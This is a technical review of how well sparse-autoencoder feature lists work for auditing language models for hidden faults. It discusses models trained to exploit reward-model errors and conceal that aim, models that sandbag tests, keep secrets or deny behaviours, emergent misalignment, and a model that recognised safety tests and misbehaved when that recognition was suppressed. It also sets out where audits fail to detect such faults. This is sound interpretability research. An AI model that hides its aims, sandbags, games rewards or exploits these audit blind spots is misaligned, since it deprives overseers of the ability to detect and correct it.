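Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for nearly the reverse, in which a general feature for fruit replaces those for apples, bananas and pears. They assume that each fruit's vector is a shared fruit direction plus a perpendicular part of length $\alpha$, and that each active feature costs $\lambda$. If $k$ fruits are active, encoding them separately costs $\lambda k$, while the fruit feature alone costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The general feature is cheaper when

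$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

A general feature never replaces a specific one when only one fruit is active, because the fruit's own feature incurs the same penalty and leaves no error. In this model, a general feature would therefore replace the feature for a particular kind of deception only when several kinds are active together. That is a milder problem for an audit, because the remaining feature is still labeled as deception. But the formula ignores limits on dictionary size and compares only these two ways of encoding. It was roughly right for trained TopK dictionaries in 12 of 16 artificial settings.

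### What the dictionary never learned

Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but Anthropic found features for only about 60% of them in its 34-million-feature dictionary. Rarer concepts were more likely to be missing, which fits Peng and colleagues' theory that dictionaries learn the most common features first. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) cites the resulting estimate that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens may need a dictionary of a billion features.

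Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested feature recovery on artificial data whose true features they knew. They generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time and frequencies from 3 in a million to 6 in 100. Four types of dictionary, all with the correct size and sparsity, explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK dictionary recovered 43% of the true features and the other three only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them the most frequent ones. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, so it had missed features because they were rare, not because there were so many.

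An audit may be able to avoid missing rare features. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), a dictionary for 16,384 artificial features in 768 dimensions scored about 0.95 on the least frequent quarter of those features, where 1 is perfect. But the frequencies came from a sample of 500,000 examples, and a real model's trigger could easily be too rare to appear in a sample that size.

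The usual quality scores don't reveal such gaps. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B while keeping either the feature directions or the encoder weights at or near their random starting values. These dictionaries scored close to ordinary ones on label quality (0.87 against 0.90), classification from a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and targeted edits to the model (0.73 against 0.72). Good scores are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the features the model uses. The comparison doesn't show that ordinary features are meaningless, because in one version the directions could still move up to 37 degrees, which leaves plenty of room for learning.

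A dictionary trained on more relevant text can recover some of what is missing. Muhamed and colleagues started with 9,200 tokens of physics papers, retrieved 13.9 million tokens of similar text from a web collection, and continued training a general dictionary on it. The result covered a much larger share of rare physics words than the same dictionary trained further on general text. They also tried a loss that emphasises the worst-reconstructed examples. For $B$ examples with losses $\mathcal{L}_i$, it is

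$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} e^{t\mathcal{L}_i}\right)$$

If 999 examples have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 20, the ordinary average is 1.02. With $t = 1$, this formula gives 13.1, nearly all of it from the one high-loss example, so training concentrates on that example.

This approach suits an auditor who suspects something specific and can supply a few examples of it. It is less useful for finding unknown problems. Web text will contain plenty of deception, but perhaps nothing like a behaviour the model picked up in later training.

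### What is in the reconstruction error

The reconstruction error $x - \hat{x}$ contains whatever the dictionary lacks or represents badly. To find out how much of this error follows a pattern, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for the linear map that best predicts it from the activation vector, using public dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The map explained 15% to 72% of the error's variance, depending on the dictionary. A linear formula for the error's squared length did better, explaining 70% to 95% of its variance.

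Missing features would produce this pattern, because if the dictionary has no feature for some direction, the error contains the part of $x$ along that direction, which is a linear function of $x$. The linear part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, presumably because they learned more features. The nonlinear part stayed about the same size in the middle layers when sparsity was held fixed, and a dictionary trained on it learned features that were less interpretable. Both parts raised the model's next-token loss in proportion to their size, so a larger dictionary would probably recover some, but not all, of the missing content that affects the model's predictions.

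Larger dictionaries mostly reconstructed the same tokens poorly as smaller ones did, so an auditor can't assume that a bigger public dictionary will capture what a smaller one misses. The choice of training text may help more. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), dictionaries trained on clinical text left a smaller reconstruction error than general ones, and that error had less linear structure.

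The auditor can at least estimate how much a reply depends on the error by treating it as one more feature. With $m$ as the measured output, its attribution is

$$(x - \hat{x}) \cdot \nabla m(x)$$

A large value means that the list leaves out something important to this reply. A small value is less conclusive, because contributions within the error can cancel. This measure is still a better guide than explained variance, which massive activations can inflate, as Delisle and Tan showed.

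### Behaviours spread over many directions

Some behaviours may not correspond to a single direction. Slanted advice, for instance, could consist of many small choices of wording and emphasis. In January 2026, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* proved that TopK can lose most of a signal spread across many directions, even if the dictionary contains all of them.

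The proof uses a simplified activation vector with two parts. One is a cue, such as the word "wait" in a passage of reasoning, which has a single direction. The other is a random signal spread evenly over $r$ directions, all perpendicular to one another and to the cue. If TopK keeps the $K$ largest components, the expected share of the spread-out signal that survives is at most

$$\frac{K}{r}\big(2\ln(2r) + 2\big)$$

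Each direction holds $1/r$ of the signal's energy on average, and the largest component is expected to hold at most $2\ln(2r) + 2$ times that average. For a fixed $K$, the share held by the top $K$ components therefore falls towards zero as $r$ grows. The cue is still among the top $K$ whenever it is stronger than the $K$-th largest of the other components.

In a real model, $r$ cannot exceed the number of dimensions. With $K = 64$ and 4,095 directions, about the most that Llama-3-8B has room for, the limit is 31%. With 1,000 directions, the limit is above 100% and therefore uninformative. The expected share, calculated directly from the normal distribution, is about 12% for 4,095 directions, 33% for 1,000 and 97% for 100. TopK would therefore keep most of a behaviour spread over 100 directions, provided no other activations took up the 64 places. But the behaviour would appear as dozens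 of small activations that change from one example to the next, and none of them would stand out in a ranking.

The paper's experiments fit this account. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and text collection, the researchers took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from other text. For 45% to 90% of these features, inserting a few of the feature's most activating tokens into ordinary text raised its activation. The researchers had a language model examine 248 of the remaining features, and it found counterexamples for every one. This was a strict standard, since the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and a feature that tracked reasoning imperfectly could easily fail. The models tested can plainly produce multi-step reasoning, so an auditor who required a clean reasoning feature before concluding that a model reasons would have reached the wrong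 conclusion.

### When absence counts as evidence

Many worrying behaviours seem to have compact features. One feature strongly affected both of the misbehaving models that Dupre la Tour and Mossing studied, and amplifying a feature for secrecy made Claude 3 Sonnet plan to lie to a user. The reasoning paper itself cites studies in which single features influenced refusals, or whether a model made up facts about unfamiliar names. These results are a good reason to look for such features, and they make an all-clear more plausible than the theorem alone would suggest. But the studies set out to find individual features, so we can't infer from them what fraction of harmful behaviours have one. Even when a behaviour has a compact feature, the model may be able to produce the behaviour without it.

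An auditor cannot prove that the dictionary is complete. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* notes that Anthropic considered its own dictionaries far from complete but did not say precisely what a complete set of features would be. The auditor can, however, try to show that the audit would probably have found the suspected problem. The prompts must be likely to trigger the behaviour, and the reconstruction error should contribute little to the replies. The auditor also needs to test the procedure on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have the behaviour. If the same procedure, with the same score and the same $N$, usually puts a recognisable feature on their lists, the absence of such a feature from the audited model's list is some evidence that the model lacks the behaviour.

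How much a clean list of top features should reassure an auditor depends on how often the procedure detects affected models. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has the problem, and the procedure never raises a false alarm. If it detects 80% of affected models, a clean list lowers the chance to 0.04/0.84, or about 5%. Now suppose it achieves that 80% only when the prompts include the behaviour's trigger. If the trigger appears in 1 in 1,000 prompts, a set of 50 includes it 4.9% of the time. The overall detection rate is then 3.9%, and a clean list lowers the chance only to 19.4%. The model organisms used to measure the detection rate therefore have to show the behaviour as rarely, and spread it over as many features, as the auditor suspects the real model does. Otherwise, the measured rate would be too high.

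## Audits that read the top features of a single model

To measure how often a list of top features exposes a hidden fault, researchers need models whose faults they already know. Most of the tests so far use models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave, and one uses publicly released models that censor political topics. The lists were made in quite different ways:

| Audit | Model | Hidden behaviour | Ranking | What the auditor saw |
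|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing game, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Exploits supposed errors in how training scores its answers | No fixed score; researchers browsed active features | Training texts that activate a feature most |
| AuditBench, 2026 | Llama 3.3 70B | One of 14, such as flattery or a secret loyalty | Activation, top 50 per token | Filtered labels from 50 fixed prompts |
| Sandbagging, 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | Underperforms on some tests | Activation, and frequency in the top 10 | Labels of the leading features |
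| Secret word, 2025 | Gemma 2 9B | Gives hints about a word but won't say it | Activation, discounted for common features | 50 features |
| User's gender, 2025 | Gemma 2 9B | Assumes the user's gender and denies it | Activation, discounted for common features | 200 features |
| Coded instruction, 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | Obeys a coded instruction but won't reveal it | Discounted activation, with a minimum | 5 features |
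| Censored topics, 2026 | Qwen3 | Gives false answers about Chinese politics | Discounted activation above the feature's average | Every feature with a positive score |

An audit like this can fail because the revealing feature is missing from the auditor's list, or because the auditor sees the feature but doesn't recognize what it means. A feature can be missing because of the score used to rank features, the prompts or the autoencoder's dictionary. A better score can add a missing feature to the list, but it doesn't help the auditor interpret a feature that is already there.

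### The auditing game

Anthropic ran the first of these tests as a game between teams of researchers. One team invented 52 errors that might be made by reward models, which score another model's answers during training in imitation of human judges. One such error was giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. The team taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that these errors were real and trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited errors outside the 47, so it had apparently learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. The team then trained it never to disclose this aim.

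Four other teams, who knew none of this, investigated the model. To succeed, a team had to trace the odd behaviour to errors in reward models and list the 52 errors. The three teams that succeeded had a sample of the model's training data, and the team that failed had none.

The best team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features. One of them was most active on training documents about errors in reward models, which led the researcher to the right part of the training data. A team could then get the whole list of 52 by reading those documents or by asking the model what it knew about the subject.

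Anthropic was at first astonished, because the dictionary seemed to have exposed something the model was hiding. The researchers then gave the same sentence to an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, and it found the documents equally well. The sentence and the documents are both about AI systems that behave in unintended ways, so a feature for that topic would connect them even in a model with no hidden aim. Any ranking by activation risks false alarms of this kind.

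The dictionary had a clearer advantage in a harder test. When the model puts chocolate in an omelette recipe, searching the training data for similar text finds only more recipes. But the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some for errors in reward models, alongside those for cooking. Switching these features on and off showed that they were part of the reason the model added chocolate. This supports the premise that features on the list affect the behaviour, at least in this case.

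The game provides much less evidence about whether to trust an audit that finds nothing wrong. The teams knew that something was wrong with the model, and Anthropic eventually gave them one of the 52 behaviours to explain. No team examined a healthy model, so the game did not measure how often the same browsing would have produced a convincing but false explanation. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance, and says its results do not settle whether interpretability adds value to audits in practice.

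### A fixed list for an automated auditor

The game had too few teams and models to measure a detection rate, with four teams auditing one model. Sheshadri and colleagues measured one by replacing the human auditors with an agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, and repeating each audit 16 times. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours, using either example conversations or documents that describe the behaviour. They then trained each copy in one of two ways to deny the behaviour, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. The figures below are from the corrected version of the study, for which the researchers retrained the models that had been adding made-up user messages to their replies and ran the experiments again.

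In each run, the agent talks to the model, uses any extra tool it has, and then makes ten guesses. The run counts as a success if a language model judges any guess correct. An agent that could only chat succeeded in 35.5% of runs, partly because behaviours such as flattery are obvious in ordinary replies.

The SAE tool had no settings and returned a list prepared in advance, so the agent received the same features whatever it suspected. Without filtering, 50 features per token would have produced 50,000 entries even if the 50 prompts averaged only 20 tokens. The researchers removed features for syntax and discarded tokens whose features scored below 0.4 for sharing a common theme. They chose this threshold by trial on 12 of the 56 models, because lower values let in too much noise and higher ones discarded too many tokens.

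The list gave little benefit on any type of model. Sheshadri and colleagues show its overall success rate in a chart without stating the number, but it can be estimated from their other figures. The five tools that use the model's internals averaged about 35%. One of them, which steers the model towards honesty, scored only 22.3%, so the other four must have averaged 38% or 39%. The strongest of those four were another form of steering and the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activation vectors, so the SAE list was probably close to the 35.5% that the agent achieved by chatting alone. Each tool had 896 runs, so a difference of two or three points could easily be chance.

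The best tools used only the audited model's inputs and outputs. They had a second language model write many varied inputs, ran the audited model on all of them, and gave the agent the results. Three versions of this method raised the success rate to 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0%.

With a success rate of 35.5%, a clean audit is only weak evidence that a model has none of these behaviours. If an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has one, and the audit never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers that chance to 0.129/0.929, or about 14%. With the best tool, it falls to about 10%. The true figures could be higher, because every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour and the agent may make ten guesses without penalty. The benchmark doesn't measure how often the agent would report a behaviour in a model that has none.

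### One success and two kinds of failure

The SAE list did help with one model, whose answers were sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent identified this bias in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone and in 8 with the list. The list contained features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, and the agent followed these up by asking the model about AI policy until the bias showed.

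There are reasons to be cautious about this result. If the list had no effect, an improvement this large would have about a 0.8% chance of occurring for any one model, but among 56 models it could plausibly occur at least once by luck. The researchers had also tuned the filter on 12 models, including this one. Other tools did better on this model, with the activation oracle leading to success in 14 runs and two of the prompt-writing tools in 15. Still, the agent's questions closely followed the features' subjects, which luck alone would not explain.

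For a model that cheats at programming, the relevant subject was on the list, but the agent's reading of the list failed. When the model can't solve a problem, it writes code that returns the expected answers to the test cases and presents this as a real solution. The list included a feature labelled as input and output formats for competitive programming. The agent saw it and asked general questions about puzzles and code, but didn't check for hard-coded answers.

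In fairness to the agent, the label named only a subject, and the fault was in what the model did with that subject. An honest model might activate the same feature whenever programming contests come up. Someone who already knows the answer can easily see the connection, but an auditor has to come up with the hypothesis. Sheshadri and colleagues also distinguish checking whether evidence supports a known behaviour from working out the behaviour from the evidence.

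Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. None of the tools that use the model's internals helped the agent find this, possibly because the 50 prompts were general-purpose questions. If none of them came from an Anthropic researcher, the features behind the favouritism may never have become active, and the premise that whatever matters is near the top of the list would be false in this case. When a tool had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 on another.

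A useless list can also harm an audit by distracting the agent. On models given the more effective training against confession, tools that use the model's internals lowered the success rate by an average of 3.5 to 3.8 points. The agent wrote a limited amount in each run, so following false leads left less time for talking to the model.

### A refusal feature in a healthy model

Only one of these audits included a normal model for comparison, and it gives reason to worry about false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team tried to tell models that were sandbagging, or hiding their true abilities in a test, from honest ones. The team did not use sparse autoencoders because training one for every model would have taken too long. Afterwards, when the researchers knew which models were sandbagging, they applied a public sparse autoencoder with 65,536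 features to the two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, and to the original Llama 3.3 70B from which they had made both.

They ranked features by total activation and by how often a feature was among the ten strongest in a sample, and the two methods gave similar lists. On 100 ordinary instructions, the original model's top feature was for step-by-step mathematical and logical reasoning. Cedar's was for explaining a programming error, and it was among the ten strongest in all 100 samples. Oak's was for careful, hedged language, and its third was for rejecting the user's request. An auditor might well find errors, hedging and refusal suspicious in a model answering harmless questions.

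The logs of the actual tests tell a different story. These are the total activations of three features that an auditor might connect with sandbagging, with their ranks:

| Feature label | Original Llama | Cedar | Oak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining why it cannot fulfil an unethical request | 320.7 (1st) | Not in top 10 | 143.5 (2nd) |
| Explaining a programming error and its solution | 65.6 (5th) | 738.0 (1st) | 168.8 (1st) |
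| Careful language with appropriate hedging | Not in top 10 | 235.9 (4th) | 86.8 (4th) |

The refusal feature ranked first for the original Llama, the healthy model, which never explicitly refused anything in these tests. It was not among that model's top 20 features on ordinary instructions, so the tests themselves had raised its rank. An auditor who took refusal as a sign of sandbagging would have flagged the original Llama and cleared Cedar. The programming-error feature separates the models better, but it is also in the healthy model's top five, and some of the tests involved code.

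Another weakness of Cedar's list is that its ten leading features were apparently active in nearly every log. Nine have a count of 525 and the tenth has 523. Features that are always active cannot show which tests the model was sandbagging. On the ordinary instructions, Cedar's second-ranked feature was for Indonesian and Malay grammatical particles, and an auditor who treats a high rank as evidence of guilt would have to explain that feature's rank too.

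A feature that seemed more relevant, labeled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information", never reached the top. Taylor and colleagues found it by looking specifically for features about mistakes and hedging. Compared with the original model and with Cedar restored to full performance, Cedar activated the feature more on the tests than on ordinary instructions. But this difference appeared only after the researchers corrected for Cedar's unusually low activation of the feature on ordinary text, and it corresponded only weakly to how much Cedar was underperforming. In Oak, restoring full performance made no significant difference to the feature.

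The ranking omitted this feature, but there is no proof that the feature would have been worth reading. Nobody ablated or steered with this or any other feature in the analysis, so the premise that the score tracks an effect on behaviour is untested here. The healthy model's list does show that a suspicious label in first place is weak evidence of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues say they remain largely divided on whether the features would have helped the team.

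In a small check, they also compared their top features for single conversations with those from the interface of Goodfire, the company that made the dictionary. The overlap was 50% to 80%. The dictionary was supposedly the same, so differences in software or settings can evidently replace a good part of a list, even when the dictionary isn't retrained from another seed.

### Secrets and the prompts that activate them

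Cywiński and colleagues gave their auditor, a small language model, a much narrower task. It was told what kind of secret to look for, such as a word or the user's gender, and only had to guess the secret itself. For each feature selected by the TF-IDF-style score, the auditor received either the feature's label or the vocabulary words closest to the feature's direction.

When ordinary prompts led the model to use its secret, the features raised the auditor's success rate in most of the tests. Control features, taken in the same way from the original model before it had learned any secret, generally did not help and sometimes misled the auditor. They helped only with the coded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. The features from the model with the secret must therefore have carried information about what it had learned in training, even though the dictionaries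 came from models without the secrets.

The lists of nearby words worked better than the labels. A secret such as "gold" is a single word, and a label that describes a broad theme may leave it out. Both versions describe the same features, so the problem is in how the features are read. The small auditor also had trouble reading more than about 50 labels at once, so the researchers had to split the task into stages for longer lists.

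The features were less useful when the auditor asked for the secret directly. A model that has learned to refuse such questions can refuse without using the secret, which may leave no active feature for the auditor to find. This problem was worst for the secret word, where hardly any method worked. Ranking the features on those replies differently could not have fixed it, because the assumption that whatever matters is near the top had failed. The remedy is a prompt that makes the model use the secret.

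For the other two secrets, a much simpler method worked better than reading the features. The researchers wrote the start of the model's reply, with words such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. This exposed the secret more than 90% of the time.

The way researchers train a test model can also make its features look more useful for auditing than they are. For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word and gender models almost entirely on conversations related to the secret. This biased the models' activations towards the secret everywhere and made the secret word unrealistically easy to find. They then added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. Detection rates from the earlier models would have greatly overstated how often an audit finds a secret that a model uses only occasionally.

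### How much the labels lose

In a later study, *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) compared the same ranking with a search over stored raw activations, which doesn't use a dictionary. They recorded 26 million activation vectors from about 3,900 documents and stored each vector with its surrounding text. Given a vector from the audited model, an agent retrieves the most similar ones and reads what their texts have in common. For the secret words, the agent searched once and guessed the word from the results.

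The tests used 20 models with different secret words and prompts that asked for a hint, so the models had reason to use the secret. A guess counted if it was the secret word or closely related to it. The SAE pipeline succeeded 51% of the time, the search 73%, and the activation oracle 80%. In guessing the user's gender, where chance is 50%, the three methods were right 72%, 94% and 91% of the time, respectively. Some of these figures may come from runs that subtracted the original model's activations, since Balasubramanian and Feizi tried both with and without subtraction and reported the better result, but they say the results were similar.

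The 72% depended on a filter. Before the auditor saw the list for the gender models, the researchers removed every label that did not explicitly mention gender. Without this filter, the SAE pipeline did no better than chance. The useful features were evidently in the list, but the auditor could not pick them out. Either a better ranking or a better auditor would have helped, and the experiment cannot separate the two. The SAE result therefore relies on knowing in advance what the secret is about, so an auditor looking for an unknown fault could not use such a filter.

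In a related experiment, Balasubramanian and Feizi tested SAE features without ranking them. They took ten concepts defined by the labels of particular features and tested whether each feature was more active on texts that expressed its concept. They measured the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, which is 0.5 by chance. This was 0.70 for the SAE features and 0.89 for directions that the searching agent built from its own example sentences. Even if a ranking gave an auditor the right feature with its label, the feature would still be only a moderate guide to whether the concept is present.

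Ten concepts are not many, and the search has its own drawbacks. An agent has to work through every activation vector, and the search can only find subjects that occur in the stored texts. When the documents turned out to contain too little legal writing for another task, the researchers had to add more. But a finished dictionary can't be extended this way without further training.

### Censorship that nobody planted for the test

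Researchers planted all the faults described so far, usually through brief extra training, and such faults may be unusually easy to see in a model's activations. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by studying Qwen3 models from China. These models often refuse or give false answers when asked about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. They occasionally answer correctly, so they evidently have knowledge that their training taught them to withhold.

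The researchers trained a dictionary of about 65,000 features on general web text and chat, with no special material on China. They also removed every text containing a keyword for a sensitive Chinese topic from the collection they used to label the features. Otherwise a label could reveal a censored fact just because the fact was in the labelling text, and the dictionary would work as a search engine, as it had in the auditing game.

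A few features seemed to add information. On a question about how Falun Gong practitioners abroad organise protests, one active feature was for distributing leaflets, which practitioners often do. A question about symbols of 4 June 1989 activated two features related to protests. Most of the others reflected the words at the tokens where they were active. Casademunt and colleagues found no evidence that the features were an effective way to uncover the censored facts, although they don't rule out success with future models.

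The choice of tokens may have contributed to this. The researchers took the features from the markers that open the model's reply and from a first phrase they had written, which restated the question. Features on a restated question would be expected to mostly reflect the question. The model had not yet started to answer, so features for the facts may not have been active. Removing the Chinese topics from the labelling text could also have hidden relevant features, because a feature for a censored event would get its label from whatever else activates it and might look irrelevant. The study doesn't show whether the right features were missing from the list or were on it but misread.

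Other methods recovered a good deal of information from the same models. For each of 90 questions, the researchers took ten answers and counted a fact as revealed if the answers stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it. The 8-billion-parameter model revealed 26% of the facts without help and 73% after extra training on honest answers to unrelated questions. The 32-billion-parameter model could judge its own false answers almost as well as an uncensored model could, provided the question presented them as another model's work. Probes could also distinguish many false answers from true ones, although their paired training examples had identical replies and differed only in whether the user had asked for accurate or false information. This suggests that the activations contained information about truth. An auditor who relied on the top features would have missed a fault that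 a simple follow-up question could expose.

### Descriptions in place of a list

If reading the features is often the weak point, a language model could instead describe the activations directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents an autoencoder that turns an activation vector into a written description, then tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Anthropic, which developed the method, describes it as a response to the difficulty of interpreting the outputs of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs.

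The auditor reads a few sentences instead of a ranked list, but a short description still has to leave out most of what is in the vector. Training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the vector, so it presumably favours whatever contributes most to the vector, as the reconstruction loss of a sparse autoencoder does. A description could omit a small contribution with a large effect on the reply as easily as a list ranked by activation could. It can also include false details, as long as the rest is good enough to rebuild the vector.

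In an automated audit of a deliberately misaligned model, agents with these descriptions did better than the baselines, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. This is an advance on the 2025 game, in which the only team without the data failed. The agents still missed the hidden motivation in most audits. According to Noqta, they identified it 12% to 15% of the time, compared with under 3% for the baselines. These figures group the baselines together, so they don't show how large the improvement was over SAE features in particular.

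Anthropic compared the two kinds of autoencoder more directly in its work on CHIVE, a method for finding which changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Agents read a conversation and judged whether a particular edit to the prompt would change what the model did. Some agents could also consult a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle. None of these agents did better than an agent that had only the conversation.

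Predicting what would change a model's behaviour is a different task from finding a hidden motive, but it is close to what an auditor wants from a list of causes. The agents may also have used the tools badly, as they sometimes did in AuditBench. Output that was easier to read did not help here, which suggests that the tools did not supply the causal information the agents needed, or that the agents could not extract it even from plain English.

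## Audits that rank features by a difference between models or responses

Many of a model's strongest features tell an auditor nothing about its faults, because any model would have them on the same prompt. An auditor can remove many of these by comparing the model with something else, such as an earlier checkpoint (a copy saved during training), a clean version of the model, or responses that lack the suspect behaviour. The auditor averages each feature's activation on both sides and ranks the features by the difference. In the invented contract example, an earlier checkpoint might give these numbers:

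| Feature | Earlier checkpoint | Audited model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position marker | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Comma | 11.5 | 12 | 0.5 |
| Law | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Refusal | 2.9 | 3 | 0.1 |
| Flattery | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

The flattery feature ranked last of the five by activation but ranks first by difference. The comma feature ranks second because its activation drifted slightly, and a larger drift would have put it first. Taking the difference cancels out syntax features only if training hardly changed their activations.

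### What the comparison needs

The two models have to share a dictionary, since feature 500 in one dictionary is unrelated to feature 500 in another. Auditors usually train the dictionary on one model and apply it to both, which works only if both represent concepts along roughly the same directions. They can check that the dictionary reconstructs both models' activations equally well, but a rare new direction would barely affect this check. If the direction is active on 1 token in 1,000 and holds a tenth of the variance there, missing it raises the unexplained variance by only 0.01 percentage points. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues instead continue training the old dictionary on the changed model and look at how its features change.

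The reference model also limits what the audit can find. If the earlier checkpoint had flattered users just as much, the flattery feature's difference would be zero. An auditor comparing two checkpoints therefore can't find a fault that the model acquired before the earlier checkpoint and kept unchanged.

A well-chosen reference can remove the effects of subject matter as well as syntax. After training on bad medical advice, a model's medical features may change simply because the training data is about medicine. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* uses a comparison that cancels these changes and leaves those specific to the harmful training. It also prioritizes features that rank high for several subjects.

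An auditor can compare paired responses from one model without needing a clean model, and the comparison can expose a fault no matter when the fault arose. Dupre la Tour and Mossing used such pairs and found that attribution differences select more causal features than activation differences between models. But the auditor must already have examples of the faulty behaviour.

### The toxic persona feature

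Wang and colleagues created the fault themselves, so they could compare the faulty models with the original. They trained copies of GPT-4o on insecure code or on bad advice in a single field, such as health or car maintenance. The copies then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The researchers ran the original and nine misaligned copies on 44 questions that tend to provoke such answers, and ranked the features by their average increase in activation from the original to the copies.

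They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features at one fixed strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. For each, they then looked for the highest strength at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent. The final ten features could each make the original model misaligned, and steering the altered copies in the opposite direction reduced their misalignment.

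The strongest of the ten features ranked 10th by activation increase. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature because it responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts that tell the model to play one. The other nine ranked 31st, 55th, 89th, 249th, 269th, 274th, 340th, 401st and 573rd. A top-100 list would have contained only four of the ten, including the strongest.

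Those ranks came from questions already known to provoke the behaviour. Wang and colleagues also ranked the features using 100 examples from each training set instead of those questions. The toxic persona feature fell to 58th, so an auditor reading the top 50 would have missed it, and two of the ten features dropped out of the top 1,000. An auditor with time to read 100 labels would still have a good chance of finding the problem with this ranking.

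The increase in the toxic persona feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main comparison, but the researchers had chosen the feature partly because it increased in misaligned models. A test with mixed training data is stronger evidence. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad, but the feature was already noticeably more active at 5%. It also became more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, although it had become more deceptive on other tests.

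The feature was not very active in models that gave some misaligned answers after training on human-written text. Wang and colleagues suspect that these answers came from general incoherence, in which case its low activity was correct, but they do not rule out real misalignment.

They also acknowledge that this was a relatively easy audit. They already knew the behaviour and could grade it with a language model. The extra training was short and narrow and changed far less than a normal training run would, so the harmful features were likely to be among the largest changes.

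### What changed while Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report for a model released in 2025, applies the method to a normal training run. Anthropic trained a dictionary on one checkpoint from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It checked that reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable at other checkpoints, then compared an early checkpoint with the final model. The report lists the ten features that increased most on each of six sets of prompts, giving 60 entries, some of them repeats, from a dictionary whose index numbers go above one million.

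Four of the sets contained scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, for example by blackmailing someone. A feature for fake or suspicious content ranked first on two of these sets, third on another and fifth on the last. Features for fiction and machine-generated text also appeared on some of the lists. These results suggested that the model had become better at recognising artificial tests, so its good behaviour in them might not carry over to real use.

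Anthropic then suppressed these features, and directions it had found in other ways, in 100 of the scenarios. Without intervention, the model said more than 80% of the time that it was being tested, and it never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the chosen directions made it mention testing less often, and suppressing some of them caused misbehaviour in up to 8% or 9% of the scenarios. Suppressing ten random features caused none. The model evidently got its perfect score partly because it recognised the tests. Even with the chosen directions suppressed, it misbehaved less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios.

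These experiments show that suppressing the features can change the model's behaviour, but the features explain little of how that behaviour normally varies. At the earlier checkpoint, their activations only weakly predicted which responses would be misaligned. An auditor could reasonably conclude that the tests were too artificial, but not that these features account for most of the model's good behaviour.

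Many syntax features can also remain on the lists after subtraction. On ordinary chat questions, nine of the ten most increased features concerned the form of a conversation, such as the colon after "Human:" or the first word of a question. Post-training teaches a model to hold conversations, so these features reflected real changes, but they were of little use to an auditor. Even the lists for the misbehaviour tests included features for word fragments and the punctuation of data files.

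Anthropic also looked at the features that had decreased most. On the misbehaviour tests, these included one for mystical and often harmful AI characters and one for prompts that describe misaligned AIs. On questions about the model's opinions, a feature for AI self-reflection decreased the most.

Anthropic used sparse autoencoder features again in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, together with activation oracles and attribution graphs.

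### Concealing and confessing responses

A small independent analysis in 2026 compared responses instead of models. It used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to exploit errors in reward models and hide this aim, as in Anthropic's auditing game. The data contained 3,573 prompts, each with one response that conceals the aim and one that confesses it. The analyst ran both through the model and compared the activations of all 65,536 features in a public dictionary. After correction for the number of features tested, 43 were significantly more active on the concealing responses.

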